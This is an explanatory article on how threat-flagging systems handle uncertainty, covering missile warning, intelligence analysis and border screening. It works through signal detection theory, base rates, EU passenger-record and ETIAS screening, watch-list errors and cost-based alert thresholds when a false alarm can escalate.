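# How threat-flagging systems should handle uncertainty when a false alarm can escalate

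## What a threat flag is and how a false one escalates

A threat-flagging system examines a stream of people, objects or events and marks, or flags, some of them as possible threats. Missile-warning networks flag heat sources and radar tracks, intelligence services flag intercepted messages and shipping records, and border agencies flag travellers and cargo. The evidence for a flag is nearly always incomplete, so some flags are false alarms, raised when there is no threat.

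Most false alarms waste a few minutes of someone's time, but some set armed forces in motion while another state watches. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes a recent near-miss in which US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because an analyst's AI chatbot had misidentified its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons program.

### From signal to response

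Threat-flagging systems everywhere follow much the same steps from evidence to action. A sensor or a document supplies a signal. Software, or a person following a rule, compares the signal with a standard and may raise a flag. An operator reviews the flag and decides whether to report it. The report may be one spoken sentence or a ten-page assessment, and someone with authority orders a response based on it.

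In missile warning, infrared sensors on satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust, and ground radars track objects in flight. Software compares their readings with the pattern of a launch. The officer on watch then has a few minutes to judge whether the flag means an attack, a test or a fault, since an intercontinental missile flies for only about half an hour. The officer must report how many missiles there are, where they came from, where they seem to be going, and how far the data can be trusted. A head of state may then wait, raise the alert level or retaliate before the warheads land. The officer's judgment can matter a great deal. Messmer (2025) recounts in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that in September 1983 a Soviet duty officer judged an alarm false and did not report an attack.

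Intelligence analysis is slower and relies more on documents. The signal may be a ship's manifest, an intercepted call or a photograph of a building site. The flag is an analyst's conclusion that, for instance, a cargo differs from its paperwork. An AI analyst, meaning an AI model (usually a large language model) that reads evidence and writes or drafts the assessment, may now do part of this work. The flag and the report tend to merge, because the sentence that first states the suspicion is often the one that circulates. A commander on another continent may see that sentence and none of the evidence for it.

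At a border, the signal may be an X-ray image of a suitcase, a radiation reading from a lorry, or a name that resembles one on a watch list. A flag sends the traveller or the cargo to a second officer, who opens the bag or asks more questions. The report may be a single line on a screen, and the person who decides often stands a few metres from the scanner. The search usually shows whether the flag was right, so a border agency can count its false alarms much more easily than the threats it let through.

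AI can be used at several points in this chain, and it does not always make matters worse. Messmer argues that pattern recognition in early-warning systems could give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis, but that the same software could identify an attack where there is none. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, expect well-used automation to make nuclear operations more reliable, but they warn that an operator under pressure may defer to the machine instead of exercising judgment, a tendency called automation bias.

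### Four outcomes and one threshold

Either the threat is real or it is not, and either the system flags it or it does not. That makes four possible outcomes.

| | System raises a flag | System raises no flag |
|---|---|---|
| **Threat is real** | Hit | Miss |
| **No threat** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of real threats that the system flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. These two rates determine the other two, since every real threat that is not a hit is a miss. A false-alarm rate of 1 percent means that the system flags one in every hundred harmless cases, or ten thousand in a million. It does not mean that 1 percent of the flags are false, though readers of test results often take it that way.

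Most flags are based on a score. *Signal Detection Theory*, a handbook chapter by Landy, uses the example of a foggy street at night. The sound of footsteps, a faint outline and a trace of perfume combine into a single number for the strength of the evidence that somebody is approaching. The number is higher on average when somebody is there, but it varies from one occasion to the next, so an empty street will sometimes produce a higher number than an occupied one.

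The threshold is the score above which the system raises a flag. Because the scores of real threats and harmless cases overlap, no threshold eliminates both misses and false alarms for a given detector and given evidence. Lowering the threshold turns some misses into hits but also turns some correct rejections into false alarms. Raising it does the reverse.

Engineers plot this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis, the hit rate on the vertical axis, and a point for each threshold. Suppose a detector's scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for threats and one for harmless cases, with averages two standard deviations apart (the standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores spread). Wixted (2026), in the encyclopedia article *Signal Detection Theory*, gives two points for such a case. With the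 threshold midway between the averages, the hit rate is 84 percent and the false-alarm rate is 16 percent. Lowering the threshold to the average score of the harmless cases raises the hit rate to 98 percent, but the detector then flags half of the harmless cases. Under the same model, a threshold at the average score of the threats reduces the false-alarm rate to 2.3 percent, but the detector misses half of the threats.

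Better evidence, such as a sharper satellite image, moves the two bell curves apart and lifts the whole ROC curve towards the top left corner, where a perfect detector would be. Changing the threshold only moves the system along its existing curve. The usual measure of a detector's quality is d′ ("d prime"), the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Here, d′ = 2.

Wixted, whose own example is a memory test for faces, uses these figures to show the problem with summarising a detector by the percentage of cases it gets right. On a test with equal numbers of threats and harmless cases, the same machine is right 84 percent of the time at the middle setting and 74 percent at either the lenient or the strict one. A buyer who saw only these percentages could mistake two settings of one machine for a better machine and a worse one. The 74 percent figure also describes both a system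 that misses half of all attacks and a system that raises the alarm at half of all harmless events, and people who have to live with the consequences will want to know which one they are getting.

Drawing a ROC curve requires cases where the truth is known. Border agencies can create these by sending test items through the scanner. Missile-warning crews can observe test launches and space launches to measure how often a sensor detects a rocket, but nobody has had the chance to measure how often the whole warning chain would recognise a nuclear attack. The shortage also affects AI models. Messmer notes that little data from nuclear crises exists for training them.

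The mathematics behind all this is signal detection theory. The Association for Psychological Science's *John Swets*, a profile of the psychologist who did most to spread the theory, credits the idea to radar experts of the Second World War. Acoustics Today (2021) places the formal theory at the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group in the 1950s. *The theory of signal detectability* (Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, 1954) stated the problem in its simplest form: an observer watches a fluctuating voltage and must decide whether it is noise alone or a signal plus noise.

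A ROC curve doesn't show the base rate, which is the share of real threats among everything the system examines. The base rate and the two rates on the curve together determine precision, the share of flags that are real threats. When threats are rare enough, even an excellent detector can have poor precision.

The likelihood ratio measures the weight of a piece of evidence. It is the probability of that evidence if the threat is real, divided by its probability if there is no threat. For a bare flag from the textbook detector, the ratio is about 22 at the strict threshold, 5 at the middle one and 2 at the lenient one, so an operator who doesn't know the threshold doesn't know how much weight to give the alarm. Some systems give a probability instead of a bare alarm. For these, calibration matters, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the threats turn out to be real.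 If a system is well calibrated, about seven in ten of the events it rates at 70 percent are real.

### When the other side answers

Landy gives airport baggage screening as an example where a false alarm does little harm. It leads to a closer search and an annoyed passenger, whereas a miss could let somebody try to blow up the plane. The search is still a burden, especially for a traveller whom the system flags on every trip. But that burden ends when the search does, and the search also shows whether the flag was correct.

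Responding to a false missile warning can create evidence that seems to support it, unlike in the baggage hall, where the response tests the flag. This happens because the people the response is aimed at can see it. Suppose that country A's system flags an attack that is not coming. As a precaution, A disperses its bombers and puts its missile crews on alert. Officers in country B know nothing about the flag, but they see a rival preparing for war, and their own warning system correctly flags the preparations. B then raises its alert. Analysts in A, who have been looking for confirmation of the first flag, find it in the real movement of B's forces. Even if A's engineers trace the original fault ten minutes later, A still has to deal with a rival on high alert.

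How far such an exchange goes depends on which actions each side sees as crossing a line. Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one party sees as crossing a significant line, and the parties need not agree on where the lines are. During NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for one target for purely practical reasons, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the first use of cruise missiles as a major escalation.

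That was inadvertent escalation, which Horowitz and colleagues define as an intentional act that crosses an adversary's red line without the actor knowing it. Accidental escalation results from an event that nobody in charge intended, through a malfunction, a human error or a loss of control over forces. On 24 August 1940, German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, and the exchange contributed to the German decision to bomb British cities in earnest. Escalation is deliberate when a state knowingly crosses a line because it expects to gain, as Germany did when it began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War.

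A false alarm fits these categories badly. If A's dispersal of bombers alarms B, the escalation is inadvertent. If A's leader believes the warning and orders a strike, the order is deliberate but rests on an error. HCSS's *Preventing The Unthinkable* (2022), a study of possible escalation between Russia and the West by a research centre in The Hague, counts a Russian attack based on erroneous intelligence as unintentional. That classification seems right, and it has practical consequences. States try to prevent deliberate escalation by deterrence, persuading an adversary that it would come off worse. Deterrence offers little protection against a leader who thinks the attack has already begun. It may even lead that leader to order a strike sooner, if the leader expects to lose the missiles on the ground.

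Errors of this kind have seldom led to war. Horowitz and colleagues know of no accidental war, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, notes that few conflicts have begun without policymakers' authorization, although incidents can escalate a crisis. This record is less reassuring about false alarms, because policymakers can receive one through the proper channels and believe it.

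On 4 August 1964, two days after a real attack by North Vietnamese patrol boats, two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin fired for hours at attackers who were not there. President Johnson responded by ordering air strikes on North Vietnamese naval facilities, and within days Congress authorized him to use force. The false alarm helped to widen the war through authorized decisions, so a count of unauthorized wars would not include it.

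Setting the system to flag less often is not enough by itself, because on any given ROC curve fewer false alarms mean more missed attacks, and a missed attack can be as serious as a false alarm. The people who build or run such a system have to decide what it should report when the evidence is uncertain, who should receive the report, and what recipients may do based on it.

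## Estimating how often a flag is right: the evidence from border screening

Because border agencies screen huge numbers of people and can check many of their flags on the spot, borders are a good place to see what happens to precision when threats are rare. The calculation needs Bayes' rule, which is simplest when written in odds:

odds of a threat after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio of the flag

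Odds compare the number of threats with the number of harmless cases, so one threat among ten travellers means odds of 1 to 9. The rule works because the system flags a number of threats equal to all threats times the hit rate, and a number of harmless cases equal to all harmless cases times the false-alarm rate. The ratio of these two numbers is the odds among the people flagged.

Suppose that 100 million people cross a border in a year and that 100 of them are real threats. A detector catches 99 percent of the threats and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. Before a flag, the odds that a given person is a threat are about 1 to 1,000,000. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 divided by 0.001, or 990, so a flag raises the odds to about 1 to 1,010. Over the year, the detector flags 99 threats and about 100,000 innocent people, so roughly one flag in a thousand is right.

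This machine is 99.9 percent accurate, and a flag makes a traveller nearly a thousand times more likely to be a threat. But only one traveller in a million is a threat to begin with, so only about one in a thousand flagged travellers is. An officer who treats every flagged traveller as a probable terrorist will almost always be wrong.

### Which improvement helps most

Engineers can try to catch more of the threats, flag fewer innocent people, or screen a population in which threats are more common.

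| Change to the example | Threats found | Innocent people flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,011 |
| Hit rate rises from 99% to 100% | 100 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,001 |
| False-alarm rate falls from 0.1% to 0.01% | 99 | 10,000 | 1 in 102 |
| Agency screens only 1 million travellers, who include 90 of the 100 threats | 89 | 1,000 | 1 in 12 |

Raising the hit rate to 100% barely improves precision, because the detector was already catching nearly every threat. The change may still be worthwhile, since it stops one more threat. Cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold improves precision almost tenfold. If engineers changed only the false-alarm rate, they would have to cut it to about one in a million to make a flag as likely to be right as wrong.

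Narrowing the population gives the best result here only because the example assumes that 1 percent of travellers include 90 percent of the threats. Selecting that 1 percent is itself a form of detection, with a likelihood ratio of about 90, and the agency needs evidence that it works. A random 1 percent would contain about one threat, and precision would not change. Narrowing also misses the ten threats among the travellers nobody screens. The gain in precision shrinks if the detector relies on the same clue as the selection. For example, an agency counts the same clue twice if it selects passengers because they are on a smuggling route and then runs software that flags people for taking that route.

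### European passenger records

Airlines flying into or out of the European Union send each country's Passenger Information Unit the passenger name record (PNR) for every booking. Each record may include the itinerary, contact details, payment method and baggage, and nobody has verified any of it. Software compares the records with databases of wanted people and objects, and with criteria the unit has set in advance, such as a route that is longer and more expensive than a tourist or business traveller would choose. Staff then review each match by hand and either discard it or pass it to the police or another authority.

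According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020), the software flagged 0.25 percent of passengers in 2018, the first year, and the units passed on 0.04 percent of passengers after review. In 2019, the second, the software flagged 0.59 percent and the units passed on 0.11 percent. The units therefore discarded 84 percent of the flags in 2018 and 81 percent in 2019.

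In June 2022 the EU's highest court, the CJEU, relied on the same document when it ruled on the system in *Ligue des droits humains*, a case referred by Belgium's Constitutional Court. The judges said that "at least five out of six" matches in 2018 and 2019 were wrong. Five in six is 83 percent, and the published percentage was at least that high for 2018 but slightly lower for 2019.

One confirmed match in five or six looks far better than one right flag in a thousand. Much of the difference arises because the units search for fugitives, drug smugglers and human traffickers as well as terrorists, so the base rate is higher than in the worked example. The units also use an easier standard of "right". A reviewer may confirm only that the passenger is the person in the database, or that the booking deserves a closer look. EU law does not require member states to count how often the police then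 found anything. At a minimum, they must report how many passengers' data they collected and exchanged and how many people they identified for further examination. The European Commission acknowledges that the national figures are not standardised enough for hard quantitative analysis. The figures therefore put a rough ceiling on precision, and they don't show how many threats were missed.

The Commission does list successes. One passenger, previously unknown to the police, was carrying four kilograms of heroin, and the booking matched criteria that officials had written after arresting other smugglers. Cases like this persuaded the CJEU that false matches make the system less suitable, but not unsuitable. But the court added that the system's suitability depends essentially on how well the human review works.

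They required staff to examine every match individually, using objective criteria, and to keep records of what they did. Staff may pass a match on only if it gives rise to a reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime. The authorities that receive it must prefer the reviewer's conclusion to the software's, and they may not take a decision that significantly harms a person based on the automated result alone. The criteria must cover exonerating circumstances as well as incriminating ones. This requirement is sound statistically as well as legally, because an exonerating fact has a likelihood ratio below 1 and so lowers the odds, while a system that counts only suspicious facts can never lower anyone's score.

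The court also barred member states from processing PNR data from flights within the EU unless they face a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable, according to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022). The court reached this limit by weighing fundamental rights, but it also reserves the widest screening for times when the base rate is plausibly higher.

The ruling only partly satisfied privacy campaigners. *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court*, by the digital-rights network EDRi, welcomed the limits on flights within the EU and expected them to hinder governments that want similar data from trains and buses. A harder objection is that EU law allows such an intrusion on the remaining flights only where it is strictly necessary, which is an odd description of a measure whose matches are mostly wrong. If reviewers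 are good at removing the wrong matches before anyone stops a passenger, that is a fair answer, but the court did not say how many errors would be too many, before or after review.

The ruling also bars self-learning systems that change the criteria or their weighting without human intervention or review. The CJEU reasoned that if nobody can work out why a program matched a passenger, the reviewer can't check the match and the passenger can't contest it in court. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, found the passage ambiguous and read it as allowing some machine learning under very strict conditions. A model that engineers train once, freeze and submit to officials for approval doesn't change its own criteria, so on a narrow reading it isn't banned. But it may be just as opaque, and the court's reasoning about opacity applies to it equally.

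### ETIAS: rules without results

The EU plans to extend automated screening to visitors who need no visa. Under the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS), they will apply online for a €20 permit before travelling to any of 30 countries. The *ETIAS Info Pack* (2026), an official leaflet from February, gives the last quarter of 2026 as the start date and lists "ETIAS will start in 2027" among the media's common mistakes. By August the official website had dropped that date and described the system as not in operation, according to The Connexion's *Delay forecast for EU travel authorisation scheme after website changes*. In November a Macedonian news report, Пари's *ПАТУВАЊА ВО ЕУ*, gave 2027 as the expected start, with no firm date. ETIAS therefore has rules but no record yet of hits and false alarms.

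Software will compare each application with EU databases, a watch list and a set of screening rules. According to a Verfassungsblog article on the EU border agency Frontex, the European Commission defines the risks for these rules from statistics, including abnormal rates of overstaying and of refusals at the border, and Frontex turns them into risk indicators. Under *The ETIAS Screening Rules and the ETIAS Watchlist*, a chapter of the regulation, the indicators may combine age range, sex, nationality, country and city of residence, level of education and occupation. They may not be based on sex or age alone, or on race, religion or political opinion at all.

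Traits that millions of people share are weak evidence. Suppose that 1 percent of all visitors overstay, but 3 percent of visitors from a certain city in a certain line of work do. That group's rate is abnormally high, at three times the overall rate. Yet if the system flagged everyone in the group, 97 of every 100 flags would be for people who were going to leave on time.

The rules for the watch list are better in one respect. Before Europol or a member state adds an entry, it must estimate how the entry would affect the share of applications that staff have to process by hand. It therefore has to consider false alarms in advance, and an entry with little more than a common surname ought to get a high estimate.

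### Names and faces

Matching a traveller to a watch list means deciding whether two records describe the same person. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2006 that agencies had referred tens of thousands of names to the government's Terrorist Screening Center since December 2003. About half were misidentifications, mostly of people whose names resembled one on the list. Senator Edward Kennedy told a Senate hearing in 2004 that airline staff had repeatedly stopped him for this reason.

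Checking dates of birth as well as names makes mistaken identity much less likely. Adults' birth dates are spread over some 20,000 days, so a stranger with the same name has about one chance in 20,000 of sharing the date. Since 2009 the Secure Flight programme has required airlines to collect passengers' full names, dates of birth and gender, which the government compares with the list. This helps prevent mistaken identity, but a perfect match still produces a false alarm if the suspicion recorded in the entry is wrong. In 2007 the US Justice Department's inspector general tested 105 watch-list records that the center's staff had already checked, and found errors or inconsistencies in 38 percent. These counts are about twenty years old, so they are better evidence of how such errors arise than of how common they are today.

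Face recognition has the same weakness, and false matches become more likely as the list grows. Suppose a system wrongly matches two different faces once in a million comparisons. If it compares each traveller with a list of 10,000 suspects, about 1 percent of innocent travellers will match somebody. For 100 million travellers, that is about a million false matches. The American system for checking departing passengers avoids many false matches by comparing each face only with a small gallery of the people booked on the flight. With 300 faces in the gallery, the chance of a false match falls to about 3 in 10,000 per traveller.

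The error rate also differs between groups of people. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology found in 2019 that many algorithms for comparing two photographs produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, though the gap varied widely between algorithms. In the example with 10,000 suspects, a rate ten times higher would mean false matches for almost one innocent traveller in ten. An average for all passengers would hide this difference. Performance also depends on how a system is used. In 2020, GAO found that the American exit system had exceeded its accuracy goals but missed its goal of photographing 97 percent of passengers, because airlines did not photograph everyone consistently.

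### What a false flag does to a traveller, and to the next estimate

Escalation at a border usually means that officials take increasingly serious steps with one person. An officer might take a traveller aside and search their luggage for forty minutes, causing them to miss their flight. If a question remains, the officer may detain the traveller, refuse entry or call another agency. Each step makes the next easier to justify, even when no new evidence has come in.

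A wrong flag can contribute to severe harm. In 2002 American officials detained Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer who was changing planes in New York, and sent him to Syria, where his jailers tortured him. Canadian police had earlier asked the Americans to put him on a border lookout. They had described him as an Islamic extremist with suspected links to al-Qaeda, without saying that they had no evidence for this. A Canadian public inquiry cleared him in 2006.

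Even in milder cases, the officer records the search, and a later system may treat the record as a reason for suspicion. If earlier searches raise a traveller's score, one false match leads to a second search, which raises the score again. The evidence against the traveller seems to accumulate, but it all comes from the original error.

The same thing can happen to a whole group, distorting the base rate used in Bayes' rule. Take two air routes, each with 100,000 passengers and 100 smugglers. Customs officers search one passenger in ten on the first route and one in a hundred on the second, choosing at random within each. They catch about ten smugglers on the first route and one on the second. An analyst who counts arrests will conclude that the first route is ten times as dangerous and will send more officers there. Dividing arrests by searches gives the correct rate, 1 in 1,000 on both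 routes. This correction no longer works once officers use a score to choose whom to search, because the people they search then differ from the people they let pass.

ETIAS could run into this problem from its first year. *The ETIAS Screening Rules and the ETIAS Watchlist* includes abnormal rates of refusal by ETIAS itself among the statistics that may define a risk. Someone the system keeps out never gets the chance to go home on time, so a wrong refusal looks the same as a right one in the statistics and can help justify later ones. The regulation requires officials to review the specific risks at least every six months, but a review that uses the same refusals will tend to find the rules sound.

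The remedy is to search a small random sample of people whom the system did not flag and to record those results separately. This works well for smuggling but badly for very rare threats, because finding nothing in n random searches shows only, with 95 percent confidence, that the true rate is below about 3 in n. Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand takes about three thousand searches that find nothing, and ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about three million. Any base rate for terrorism is therefore partly a guess, and a precision calculated from it should be reported with a wide range.

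### When a cheap second check is enough

There is a good case for accepting low precision when flags can be checked. In the worked example, the detector flags about 100,000 innocent people. If each flag leads to a ten-minute search, the searches take under 17,000 hours in total, which is about a year's work for ten full-time officers. Suppose the search finds 95 percent of the real threats among the flagged travellers and wrongly confirms 1 percent of the innocent ones. About 94 threats and 1,000 innocent people remain, so one flag in twelve is now right. A second search of the same quality, if its errors were independent, would leave about 89 threats and 10 innocent people. About nine in ten of the remaining flags would then be right, but the two searches would have missed about ten threats that the detector had flagged. The best threshold then depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared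 with a miss.

The argument depends on a second check that brings new evidence. A reviewer who reads the same booking record as the software, and trusts the software, adds very little. Opening a suitcase does provide new evidence, because its contents don't depend on how the scanner classified them. But some flags can't be resolved by a physical search. An officer can establish in minutes that a bag holds no explosives, but may never establish that a passenger has no plans to join an armed group abroad.

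The check must also come before the harm, and Arar had no effective check before his removal. The harm must not fall repeatedly on the same people because of their name or place of birth, a pattern that an average of minutes lost per passenger would hide. Staff also need enough time and attention to do the check properly, and they become less attentive when nearly all the flags they see are false.

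### Rare targets are easier to miss

People who do the checking also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in cluttered images, a laboratory stand-in for baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

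When the detector is a person, the hit rate depends on the base rate, which complicates the worked example, where the hit rate was fixed. Screeners who catch 93 percent of weapons in a test that puts one in every second bag could catch only 70 percent at work, or less, because real weapons appear in far fewer than one bag in a hundred.

Later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues (2007), with simulated X-rays of luggage, traced the effect mostly to a shift in the threshold for reporting a target. Searchers who seldom find anything come to demand stronger evidence, so they miss more targets but also raise fewer false alarms. Their ability to tell weapons from harmless objects stays about the same. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff offered a less worrying explanation in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007): people get into the rhythm of answering "no" and press the button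 too soon. When volunteers could take back an answer, the effect largely disappeared. But Wolfe's group found that letting searchers correct their answers did not solve the problem when the images of bags were more realistic.

Professional screeners also miss a larger share of threats when threats are rare. Wolfe and colleagues (2013) tested 125 newly trained American airport screeners, who detected a larger share of the threats when half of the bags contained one than when at most one bag in twenty did. In a final round with few threats, right after the round with many, they did better than they had at the start. Brief practice with frequent threats and immediate feedback seems to reset the threshold for a while, but the experiment covered a single session and did not establish how long the benefit lasts on a real shift.

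## Setting the threshold when a false alarm can start a conflict

Airport screeners shift their thresholds without noticing, but whoever designs a warning system has to choose one. The choice depends on how likely the threat is and how much harm a response would prevent if the threat is real or cause if it isn't. Decision theory combines these in a short formula that works well for baggage searches, but one of its terms becomes very hard to estimate when armed forces are involved.

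### The cost rule

Suppose that responding to a real threat saves an amount B, compared with not responding, and that responding to a false alarm costs C. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, given all the evidence so far. On average, a response gains p × B and loses (1 − p) × C. It is worthwhile when the gain exceeds the loss, and rearranging that condition gives the rule:

respond when p > C / (B + C)

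B and C can be measured in lives, money or any other unit, because only their ratio matters. If B is 99 and C is 1, the threshold is 1 percent, so an officer should be willing to open a hundred suitcases to find one bomb.

A low threshold makes sense for earthquake alerts. Lin (2019), in *Earthquake early-warning system will mean false alarms but it's still worth it*, describes a simulation by American seismologists, who asked whether people would be better off with more warnings, including more false ones, or with warnings only when shaking was certain. They concluded that the extra false alarms were worth tolerating. An unnecessary alert may stop a train for a few minutes, but it doesn't make an earthquake more likely.

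The rule can also show how strong the evidence must be. In odds, the condition is p / (1 − p) > C / B. By Bayes' rule, with π as the base rate, that becomes:

respond when likelihood ratio > (C / B) × (1 − π) / π

If one event in a thousand is a real threat, B = 99 and C = 1, the evidence needs a likelihood ratio of about 10. A bare flag from the textbook detector described earlier meets this requirement at the strict setting, where its ratio is 22, but not at the middle setting, where its ratio is 5.

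### Adding escalation

When the other side can see the response and answer it, C has two parts:

C = c + qE

Here c is the direct loss from responding to a false alarm, such as fuel and lost sleep, q is the chance that the mistaken response escalates, and E is the loss if it does. Suppose B is still 99, c is still 1, and E is 100,000, which makes a war about a thousand times as bad as the loss the response could prevent.

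| Chance that a mistaken response escalates (q) | Cost of a mistaken response (C) | Respond when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 11 | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 101 | about 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,001 | 91% |
| 1 in 10 | 10,001 | 99% |

A one-in-a-thousand chance that a false alarm escalates raises the threshold for acting from 1 percent to about 50 percent. If two officials disagree only about whether that chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100, the official with the lower estimate would act on an alarm that is 40 percent likely to be real, and the other would not.

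History can't settle their disagreement. Suppose researchers found a hundred mistaken alerts much like the one under discussion, and none had led to war. Using the arithmetic for random searches in the previous section, they could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that q is below about 3 percent, which is compatible with every threshold from 1 percent to 97 percent. The real record is weaker evidence still, because governments keep some incidents secret and no two crises are much alike.

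The risk of escalation also raises the amount of evidence a response requires. At the same base rate of one in a thousand, a q of 1 in 1,000 raises the necessary likelihood ratio from about 10 to about 1,000. The textbook detector gives a score that strong for fewer than one real threat in a hundred, so a commander who relied on that detector alone and followed the rule would ignore nearly every attack. Because raising the threshold can't solve this problem, warning systems need further, independent evidence before anyone takes a dangerous step.

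### A threshold for each response

The value of q depends on the response. Asking a second radar station what it can see is very unlikely to provoke anyone, but launching bombers might. A single alarm threshold would therefore be too high for contacting the station or too low for launching the bombers.

The threshold for one response also depends on which other responses are available. Suppose that a quiet precaution, such as telephoning crews to return to base, prevents 60 units of harm if the attack is real and causes 1 if it isn't. A public alert prevents 99 and causes 101. Compared with doing nothing, the quiet precaution is worthwhile when the probability of a real attack is above 1.6 percent, and the public alert when it is above about 50 percent. But a commander who can take the quiet precaution should compare the alert with that precaution, not with doing nothing. The alert prevents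 39 more units of harm if the attack is real and causes 100 more if it isn't, so it is the better choice only when the probability exceeds 100/139, or about 72 percent. A government that develops quieter responses therefore has reason to demand more evidence before using more public ones.

This is also a reason for warning software to report a probability instead of only an alarm. An alarm has one threshold built in, and the engineer who chose that threshold may not have known what responses the alarm would trigger.

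### One side's precaution is the other's warning

So far q has been a fixed number, but in a confrontation both sides help to determine it. *The Strategy of Conflict*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1980, first published in 1960), illustrates this with a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot for fear that the other is about to shoot out of the same fear.

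Schelling found that fears of surprise attack don't feed on each other when both sides calculate calmly. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and being the victim of surprise −0.5. Each side also has some known probability of attacking through madness or accident. Wrongly attacking and wrongly holding back each lose a side 0.5, so the cost rule sets the threshold at a 50 percent chance that the other side will attack. If each side's probability is 20 percent, neither chooses to attack, and thinking about what the other is thinking adds no danger. If one side's probability is 80 percent, both attack at once.

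Danger can compound gradually when people are nervous or depend on an imperfect warning system. Such a system may mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or the reverse. A government that comes to think an attack is more likely will lower its threshold for striking, which raises the chance that a seagull triggers its strike. Its rival is now in greater danger and has the same reason to lower its own threshold. If it does, both governments are less safe, even though each acted rationally.

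Schelling showed that both sides would be better off if they agreed to be slower to react. In the simplest symmetrical case, they would prefer to have no warning systems at all. But neither could check that the other was keeping the agreement, because a threshold consists largely of how long an officer will wait to be sure. He thought it more practical for a side to change things the other can observe, for instance by limiting its own ability to attack by surprise. The richer side might even pay to improve the poorer side's warning system. He also noted an exception to the spiral. If a rival becomes harder to surprise, attacking it by mistake has worse consequences, which is a reason to raise the threshold for attacking.

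In a simpler model, each alert provokes another alert on the opposite side with probability r. The expected number of alerts, counting the first, is 1 + r + r² + r³ and so on, or 1 / (1 − r). As r rises from 0.2 to 0.9, the expected number grows from 1.25 to 10, and the chance of ten or more alerts grows from about one in two million to 39 percent. In reality, r would change along the way, falling if the two governments talked to each other and rising if they stopped.

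Suppose every alert in the chain carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of starting a war. When r is 0.2, q for the first alert is about 1 in 8,000, and the threshold in the earlier example is 12 percent. When r is 0.9, q is about 1 in 1,000 and the threshold is about 50 percent. So the same alert requires a much higher probability in a tense month than in a calm one.

A crisis also makes a real attack more likely, which is a reason to act on weaker evidence. In this example, the ratio of C to B is about seven and a half times as high in the crisis. Commanders should accept weaker evidence than usual only if the odds of a real attack have risen by more than that, and should demand stronger evidence if the odds have risen by less. Officials who say only that "the situation is tense" have not shown which case applies.

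### Who sets the costs in practice

Few warning officers see a value for B or C. Their thresholds come from training, orders and what happens to people who make mistakes. An officer may face a public inquiry for missing an attack, but only an angry phone call for waking a general over a false alarm. If the officer regards a miss as fifty times as bad as a false alarm, the officer's personal threshold is 1/51, or about 2 percent. The best threshold for the country might be 50 percent, but the officer has little personal reason to use it because most of the harm from escalation would fall on other people.

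Institutions can react to blame in the same way. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Western intelligence services had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme. Lord Butler's inquiry into the intelligence behind the 2003 invasion later found "a tendency for assessments to be coloured by over-reaction to previous errors", as quoted in The Irish Times' *Blair unscathed despite 'flawed' intelligence*. According to *Iraq WMD assessments, pre-July 2002*, a chapter of Britain's later Iraq Inquiry, Butler saw signs that the government's Joint Intelligence Committee had made worst-case estimates of Iraqi capabilities without always saying so. Such undeclared estimates matter most for the cost rule. If an analyst raises p to be on the safe side, and a minister then applies a low threshold for the same reason, they have counted the harm of a miss twice.

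False alarms bring blame too, which pushes thresholds the other way. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts describes how the Israeli command estimated a higher probability of attack in May 1973 than in October. No attack came in May, so David Elazar, the chief of staff, lost credibility with his colleagues and could not persuade them in October, when he was right. A correct warning can also damage the credibility of the person who gives it, because it looks like a false alarm if the attacker learns that surprise is lost and cancels the plan.

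Betts concludes that no reorganisation can abolish such failures, and he calls worst-case analysis a mixed blessing because it creates new problems while solving old ones. His cases don't establish how often blame lowers a threshold and how often it raises one. They suggest that the most recent mistake has too much influence, since one memorable error is weak evidence of how the harms from false alarms and missed threats generally compare.

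### The balloons of February 2023

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina, after it had crossed the country. Two days later, the general in charge of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches the continent's airspace, admitted that his command had failed to notice earlier balloons at the time (Martinez and Seyler, 2023, *Chinese surveillance balloons during Trump, early Biden admin not spotted by NORAD*).

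NORAD's radars had been receiving more than its operators saw. Air-defence radars use "velocity gates", filters that remove slow-moving clutter, and can also filter by altitude. A retired Canadian general explained in PBS's *U.S. reveals new details about flying objects* that the data can overwhelm operators without such filters. After the balloon, NORAD lowered its threshold for raising a flag by adjusting some of the gates so that small, slow objects would show up.

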